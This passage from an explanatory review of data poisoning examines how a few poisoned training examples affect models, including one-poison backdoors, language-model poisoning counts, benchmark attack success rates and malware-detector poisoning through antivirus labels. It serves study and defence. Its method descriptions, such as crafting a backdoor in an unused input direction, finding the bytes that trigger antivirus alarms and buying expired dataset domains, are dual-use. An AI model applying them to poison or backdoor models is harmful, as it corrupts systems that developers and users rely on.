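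This also limits how far precision can fall. If an attacker flips 0.1% of the labels, the model misclassifies at most about 0.2% of inputs. Even if all these errors are assigned to one class, the precision of a class that makes up 10% of inputs can't fall below about 98%. For a class with a 1% share the limit is about 83%, and for one with a 0.2% share it is 50%. A deep network that can fit any set of labels has no such guarantee, because its set of possible rules is too large for its errors on the training set to be a good guide to its errors on new inputs.

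The attack depends on the attacker's freedom to choose which labels to flip. Diochnos contrasts the example with a result by Sloan in which the attacker can flip labels only on randomly selected examples. With enough data, the same kind of learner then tolerates any selection rate below one half, because the attacker rarely gets a majority in any large group.

By Sloan's formula, about 23,000 examples are enough to learn such a rule for 20-digit strings with less than 5% error and 95% confidence if 10% of the examples are selected at random. If 40% are selected, about 365,000 examples are enough.

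An adversary who can replace whole examples is far more dangerous than one who can change only their labels, even when the examples are selected at random. Diochnos presents Kearns and Li's classic result that no algorithm can guarantee an error below 1% against such an adversary once each example's chance of being selected reaches about 0.99%.

### One example in an unused direction

The ε² proof requires the clean loss to curve upwards in every direction. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, show what an attacker can do if it doesn't. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results, and chooses the class by whether this score is positive. Suppose the clean inputs are always zero in some direction, as with a corner pixel that is black in every image. Then no clean example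 affects the weight for that direction.

The attacker adds one example that lies entirely in the unused direction, at a distance r from zero, and labels it with the positive class. The training loss includes a penalty on large weights, so the weight w for this direction minimises

w²/2 + C · max(0, 1 − rw)

The first term is the penalty, and the second is the loss on the poisoned example, which is zero once its score rw reaches 1. C sets how much the training examples count relative to the penalty. If r is greater than 1/√C, the best weight is 1/r and the model fits the poisoned example completely. The size of the clean dataset doesn't appear in any of these expressions.

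To use the backdoor, the attacker adds a multiple of the poisoned example to any input. If clean scores lie between −5 and 5, adding more than five times the poisoned example makes every score positive. Ordinary inputs are zero in this direction, so the model scores them exactly as a clean model would. The precision of both classes on ordinary inputs is therefore unchanged, which is a stronger result than unchanged average accuracy.

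The required distance doesn't grow with the dataset as long as C, which multiplies the sum of the losses, stays fixed. If an engineer instead averages the losses over N examples and keeps the penalty fixed, C shrinks as 1/N and the required distance grows as √N.

An attacker who doesn't know of an unused direction can pick a random one. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to most data. Peinemann and colleagues prove that this works with high probability if

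r > ½(NτR + √(N²τ²R² + 4/C))

where R is the greatest length of any clean input and τ is a limit on how closely any of them lines up with the random direction. Clean examples can now oppose the poison, so the distance grows with N. With 10,000 examples, τ = 0.1 and C = R = 1, the poisoned example has to be about 1,000 times as long as the longest clean one. A simple check on the range of the inputs would catch that. The researchers don't study detection, but they report that much smaller distances were enough in their experiments.

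The attacker doesn't need to see any training examples, but does need to know the size of the dataset, the training method, and limits on the inputs and outputs. The proof also covers networks of several layers with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. It requires that the layers be very wide, that the weights stay fairly close to their random starting values, and that the attacker know how quickly the output can change near the poisoned example.

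These networks have no constant terms, so multiplying an input by ten multiplies the output by ten. If the attacker adds a large enough multiple of the poisoned example to an input, the result is almost a scaled copy of that example, and the network assigns it the same class.

The guarantee on clean inputs is weaker for networks and for random directions. It covers only the average error, so it doesn't rule out a larger change in one class.

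### Why the limit can grow while the count stays constant

The conjectured limit N/n grows with the dataset. If an input needs 1,000 clean examples, the limit is about 1,000 poisoned examples in a training set of a million and 100,000 in one of a hundred million. In the 250-document experiments, the number of poisoned documents needed hardly changed as the clean text grew. The results are compatible because N/n is an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples that even the best possible defence could tolerate. The experiments measured ordinary training, without such a defence, on a trigger that clean data doesn't contain.

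If 100,000 models each trained on a separate part of the data and voted on the output, 250 poisoned examples could change at most 250 votes. A single model trained on all the data would learn from all 250 examples. Developers are unlikely to replace one language model with thousands of small ones, because each would learn from only a tiny part of the text and perform much worse.

A formula with one parameter shows why the clean data matters in one case and not in the other. Let s be the strength with which the model has learned the attacker's rule, from 0 to 1. Each of p poisoned examples pulls s towards 1. Each of N clean examples pulls it towards 0 with strength c, and a fixed penalty pulls it towards 0 with strength Λ. The model minimises

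p(1 − s)² + Ncs² + Λs²

which gives

s = p / (p + Nc + Λ)

For a trigger that never appears in clean data, c is zero, so N drops out. The table uses invented values, with 250 poisoned examples and Λ = 50.

| Clean examples | Opposition from each clean example (c) | Strength of the rule (s) | Poison count needed for s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.83 | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 0 | 0.83 | 50 |
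| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 1,050 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 100,050 |

When c is above zero and the dataset is large, s is close to p/(Nc), so it depends on the share of poison, as in the smooth theory. When c is zero, s depends only on the count. The formula leaves out the learning rate and the number of training steps, which also affected the count in the experiments.

The ordinary inputs of a class belong in the lower half of the table, so the number of poisoned examples needed to lower the class's precision usually grows with the size of the dataset.

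## Repeated runs, replications and evidence from real data collection

Two networks trained on the same data usually disagree about some test inputs. The difference between a model trained with poison and one trained without it therefore includes ordinary variation between runs as well as the poison's effect. Many reported attack success rates are far too high for chance to explain, but small changes in one class's precision could easily be due to chance.

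### How much retraining changes by itself

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a 14-layer network on CIFAR-10 hundreds of times, varying the starting parameters, the order of the data and other random parts of training. Accuracy stayed near 90%, with a standard deviation of about a quarter of a percentage point, but any two networks disagreed on about 10.7% of the 10,000 test images. The results were similar whichever random part varied.

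They then held everything fixed and changed one starting weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent. In one case, the altered network's accuracy differed from the original's by 10 points after three epochs. The gap had nearly closed by the end of training, but over many runs the change produced almost as much variation in the final networks as all the other sources combined. Adding or removing a training example disturbs training far more than changing one weight so slightly. Someone who removes a harmless example and retrains once should therefore expect about a tenth of the predictions to change.

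Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 to test whether some were really better than others. Their accuracy averaged 94.4%, and the best and worst differed by 1.4 percentage points. The quarter of the networks that did best on one half of the test set beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points. Errors on different images were almost independent. He estimates that the standard deviation of accuracy between networks would be only 0.033 points on unlimited new images of the same kind, compared with 0.15 on the test set.

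That is reassuring about overall accuracy, but less so about any single class. A CIFAR-10 class contains a tenth of the test images, so if errors are independent, the recall of an average class varies by about 0.5 points between runs. Real differences between classes can also cancel out in the overall accuracy. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) reports on 50 networks trained at each privacy level. At ε = 8, their overall accuracy stayed between 77% and 81%, but the precision and recall of individual classes varied widely. Both varied substantially less among non-private networks of similar accuracy.

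Networks from repeated runs can also differ more when the test inputs come from a different source than the training data, as they often do in practice. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), six runs of a speech-recognition model had word error rates within 0.04 points of each other on a familiar collection of recordings, but 8.57 points apart on another. Jordan found a similar pattern in image classifiers. He also found large differences in true accuracy between runs when fine-tuning the larger version of BERT, with an estimated standard deviation of 2.1 points.

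Some published effects have disappeared once researchers accounted for randomness in training. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) cites a re-examination of methods for reducing bias in models of clinical text, which found no statistically significant improvement after doing so.

### Sampling error in one class

If a network's true recall on an ImageNet class, with its 50 test images, is 80%, the standard error of the measured recall (its typical distance from the true value) is

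√(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 0.057

or 5.7 percentage points. A five-point fall is only two or three images, so a single comparison can't establish it. For two networks tested on separate sets of 50 images, the standard error of the difference is 8 points. Detecting a true fall from 80% to 75% with 80% probability would take about 1,100 images of the class for each network. The same formula gives the standard error of precision, with the number of inputs assigned to the class in place of 50.

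Testing both networks on the same images makes the comparison sharper, because only the images that exactly one network gets right affect the result. Suppose the poisoned network loses five images that the clean one got right and gains two. Recall falls by six points, but if each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur 45% of the time. A split as uneven as six losses and no gains, which would lower recall by 12 points, would occur about 3% of the time.

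Even that would show only that these two networks differ. Two clean networks might differ just as much.

### What an adequate test needs

A fair test requires more than one control and several networks trained on each version of the dataset. Each network has its own random seed, a number that determines the program's random choices.

| Control | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| Clean data only, with the same total size and number of training steps | A change caused by a different amount of training |
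| The same number of correctly labelled examples added to the same class | A change caused by the balance of the classes |
| The same number of random examples with the same false labels | A change that any mislabelling would cause, without the attacker's choice or alteration of examples |

When the experiment removes examples, the control removes the same number at random from the same class. All the networks should classify the same test inputs, so researchers can compare their predictions input by input. For each class and run, they should report how many inputs the network assigned to the class and how many of those belonged to it. These counts would also have settled most of the doubts about the truck-sound preprint.

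Repeating the training on a single train-test split can still mislead. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) measures how often predictions change when a model trains on a different sample. Even with ten training seeds per split, this rate differed by up to 5.6 points across three splits, though the main ranking of the methods stayed the same.

Claims that poison left ordinary performance unchanged need a different test, because failing to find a difference doesn't show there is none. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, recommend choosing in advance the largest difference that would count as negligible. Researchers can then claim equivalence only if the confidence interval for the difference, usually 90%, lies entirely within that margin.

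Showing that two training methods perform equally well takes more runs than most researchers use. Knopov and Shvai re-examined a comparison of two methods with two runs each. Equivalence meant a difference of less than 0.01 in the probability that a model ranks a random positive input above a random negative one. With two runs per method, the test would show equivalence only about 3% of the time. Even if the methods were exactly equal, an 80% chance of showing equivalence would require twelve runs per method.

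By a standard approximation, showing that harmless poison changes a class's precision by less than a margin δ takes about 17σ²/δ² clean runs and the same number of poisoned runs, where σ is the standard deviation of that precision between runs. With a standard deviation of two points, a two-point margin takes about 17 runs of each kind, and a one-point margin takes nearly 70 of each.

### Influence estimates in deep networks

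Variation between runs also makes the influence of a single example hard to measure. If including an example raises the probability of a correct prediction by 0.15, to about one half, a researcher needs about 90 runs with the example and 90 without it for the difference to be twice its standard error. A single retraining is far too few, but Feldman and Zhang's ImageNet estimates easily meet this standard because they compared hundreds of networks in each group.

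Influence functions avoid retraining, but a deep network retrained from scratch can end up with quite different parameters, even on the same data. An influence estimate can therefore be accurate for small changes to the existing network but still poorly predict the result of retraining.

Linear models have less of this problem. When Summers and Dinneen made their one-bit change to a linear model, training stayed close to the original run throughout. This helps explain why influence functions worked well for logistic regression, while Usynin and colleagues report that they correlate poorly with actual retraining for deep networks. Individual influence scores from a deep network are therefore better used to choose which examples to test than to prove what those examples did.

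### The same attacks under common conditions

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) tested how much the success of poisoning attacks depends on the experimental setup. They first re-created the original experiments, with 100 trials each. The feature-collision attack, which hides a target's features in a picture of another class, succeeded 92% of the time with 50 poisoned images, compared with 53% to 70% in the original experiments described earlier.

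Then they changed one condition at a time. When the network used a more common training algorithm and trained on randomly flipped and cropped images, the success rate fell to 51%. In another test, the only change was to flip the target photograph from left to right, and the attack worked 7% of the time. Under an attack like this, new photographs of the same object would hardly affect class precision.

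The benchmark tests every attack under the same conditions, with random targets and small limits on how much each pixel can change. In the fine-tuning tests, networks already trained on CIFAR-100 learn a new last layer from 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of them poisoned. In the tests that train networks from random initial weights, 500 of the 50,000 images are poisoned. The polytope attacks surround the target's features with those of several poisoned images. Gradient matching alters the poisoned images so that training on them changes the network's parameters as training on a mislabelled copy of the target would.

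| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Original setup, re-created | Fine-tuning, network known to the attacker | Fine-tuning, network unknown | Random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye polytope | Not tested | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Gradient matching | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 26% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
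| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |

Most of the figures in the last column are close to what clean training could produce, with the clear exception of gradient matching. A network trained on clean data with 92% accuracy assigns an average test image to any particular wrong class about 0.9% of the time.

The poison rate was 1% in both kinds of test, but the results differed greatly. Schwarzschild and colleagues also varied the dataset's size while keeping the rate at 1%, and found no consistent trend across attacks. They conclude that researchers can't compare attacks on datasets of different sizes by poison rate alone.

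Later results in *SAGE* are less reassuring. It follows the same benchmark for three of the attacks, with 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and 20 trials per setting. Without a defence, bullseye polytope succeeded in 95% to 100% of trials, gradient matching in 75% to 100%, and feature collision in 15% to 35%. With the same limit on pixel changes, gradient matching succeeded in 75% of trials, compared with 26% in the earlier results. Part of the difference is probably due to the networks, because the earlier figure is an average over three types, and the attacker had access to only one of them.

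Twenty trials also leave a wide margin of error. Feature collision's success rates of 15% and 35% represent three and seven successes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On TinyImageNet, one defence seemed to raise an attack's success rate from 30% to 50%, or from six successes to ten.

The evidence on newer clean-label backdoors is firmer. *SAGE* reports that, with 500 altered images, four of them worked on 90% to 94% of triggered test images, averaged over ten runs. Each attack used its own trigger and published settings, so the results aren't directly comparable with the 1% to 3% for backdoors in the earlier benchmark. They do show that later attacks could succeed even though earlier ones failed under the 2020 conditions.

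### A comparison with one fixed seed

*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* trained three simple classifiers, none of them a deep network, on 8,000 images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. It gave random false labels to 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images and used 2,000 images for testing. The results come from a single run with one fixed seed.

Some of the falls in accuracy were too large to be explained by sampling error. With 20% false labels, logistic regression lost seven points on MNIST, more than six standard errors. But on Fashion-MNIST, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) lost 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 points as the share of false labels rose. The standard error of each accuracy is about 0.8 points, so we can't tell from these figures whether the poison affected this classifier.

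Because the study used a single seed, it also can't show how much the results depend on which labels happened to be flipped. Even linear models, which vary little when retrained on the same data, can change when different labels are flipped. The study lists average class precision among its measures, but its tables give only accuracy and macro-F1. Each class has about 200 test images, so a recall of 80% would have a standard error of almost three percentage points. The lowest poison rate, 5%, is 400 false labels spread over ten classes, so the experiment doesn't test what a few wrong examples in one class would do.

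### Control of web-scale image data

Outside the laboratory, an attacker also has to get poisoned examples into someone else's training set. According to *SAGE*, Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of web images, by buying expired domains that the datasets still pointed to. If the datasets hold 400 million and 700 million images, as their names suggest, that is about 40,000 and 70,000 images.

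This is evidence of access, but it doesn't show that anyone planted poison there or that a model trained on those images would have changed. Carlini and Terzis had separately found that a backdoor at the same poison rate worked about half the time. Together the two results make such an attack plausible, but neither measures its effect on a class's precision.

### Malware detectors that learn from antivirus labels

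In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) attack detectors that learn from antivirus labels on publicly uploaded files, the same setup as in NIST's example. Antivirus programs often look for short, specific byte sequences, while a learned detector responds to broader properties of the whole file.

They overwrite parts of a malicious file and submit each version to an antivirus program, narrowing the search until they find the bytes that trigger the alarm. Changing those bytes makes the antivirus program label the file "benign", though it still looks almost the same to the detector. Inserting byte sequences from malware into a harmless program makes the antivirus program label it "malicious". The attacker makes slight variants of the altered file, and the developer unknowingly trains the detector on them with the false labels. The detector then misclassifies the original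 file.

Yang and colleagues tested eight detectors on 30 malicious and 30 harmless target files, all of which the clean detectors had classified correctly. The table shows the average success rates when the labels came from 13 antivirus programs. The training set contained poison for all 60 targets at once.

| Poisoned files per target | Poison rate per target | Poison rate for all targets | Malware classified as benign | Harmless files classified as malware | All targets |
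|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.004% | 0.22% | 54% | 58% | 56% |
| 10 | 0.007% | 0.40% | 70% | 71% | 70% |
| 25 | 0.015% | 0.96% | 84% | 80% | 82% |
| 50 | 0.030% | 1.87% | 85% | 81% | 83% |
| 100 | 0.060% | 3.71% | 97% | 88% | 92% |

The abstract reports 92% success with a budget of 0.06% per target, but 3.7% of the training set behind that figure was poisoned. Tests with one target at a time are better evidence that a few files can be enough. Five poisoned files made four of the eight detectors miss the WannaCry ransomware. Five others made six detectors classify the main program of Kaspersky's antivirus software as malware. With 100 files, both attacks succeeded against all eight detectors.

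Some of the results suggest noise between training runs. One detector misclassified 97% of the targets with 25 poisoned files per target, but only 70% with 50. The tables give one success rate for each setting, and the ± values for ordinary performance describe the spread across poison rates, so neither shows how much the results would vary between repeated runs.

The detectors' average F1 on clean files fell from 97.43% to 97.28% at worst. Yang and colleagues don't tabulate precision, but if recall stayed the same, this fall would mean a loss of about 0.3 points of precision. The test set contains about 24,000 malicious files, so 30 new false alarms would lower the precision of "malware" by only about 0.1 points. The loss could be much larger in real use, because every copy of a popular program that the detector misclassifies counts as another false alarm, as with the repeatedly uploaded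 picture.

Yang and colleagues also submitted altered files to VirusTotal, a widely used labelling service that runs more than 70 antivirus programs. Harmless files went from no detections to an average of 26, well above the threshold of about ten commonly used to label a file malicious. Malicious files went from an average of 52 detections to 29, so the attack did not get them labelled benign. The researchers did not test whether a real developer would include the altered files in a training set, and developers who remove near-duplicates might discard many of them.

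In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) used automatic tools to disguise malware, then added disguised files with false labels to a classifier's training set. When these files made up 0.5% of the training data, the share of disguised malware that evaded the retrained classifier rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. This result measures recall on disguised malware and provides little evidence about precision on ordinary files.

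### Deployed systems

None of the studies above documents a deployed system in which a few training examples changed a class's precision. The closest case is the repeated birthday-cake images described earlier, which seem to have left a natural trigger in a publicly released model, but the researchers didn't measure the trigger's effect on precision in use. Schwarzschild and colleagues cite a survey of 28 organisations that feared poisoning more than other attacks on machine learning, but their concern doesn't show how often poisoning happens.

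Such a case would be hard to notice. A company can calculate precision only if someone checks whether inputs the system assigned to the class belong to it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 85%, it would have to check almost 700 of these inputs before the change and almost 700 after it. Precision can also fall because the class has become rarer among the inputs.

Finding the cause would be harder still. Companies often change the model, the data and the training settings together, so an investigator would have to retrain several times with and without the suspected examples, changing nothing else. That requires the original data, enough computing power and a correct guess about which examples to suspect. Inspecting the data may not reveal them. *SAGE* cites a study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisoned examples whose content had changed but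 whose labels still looked correct.
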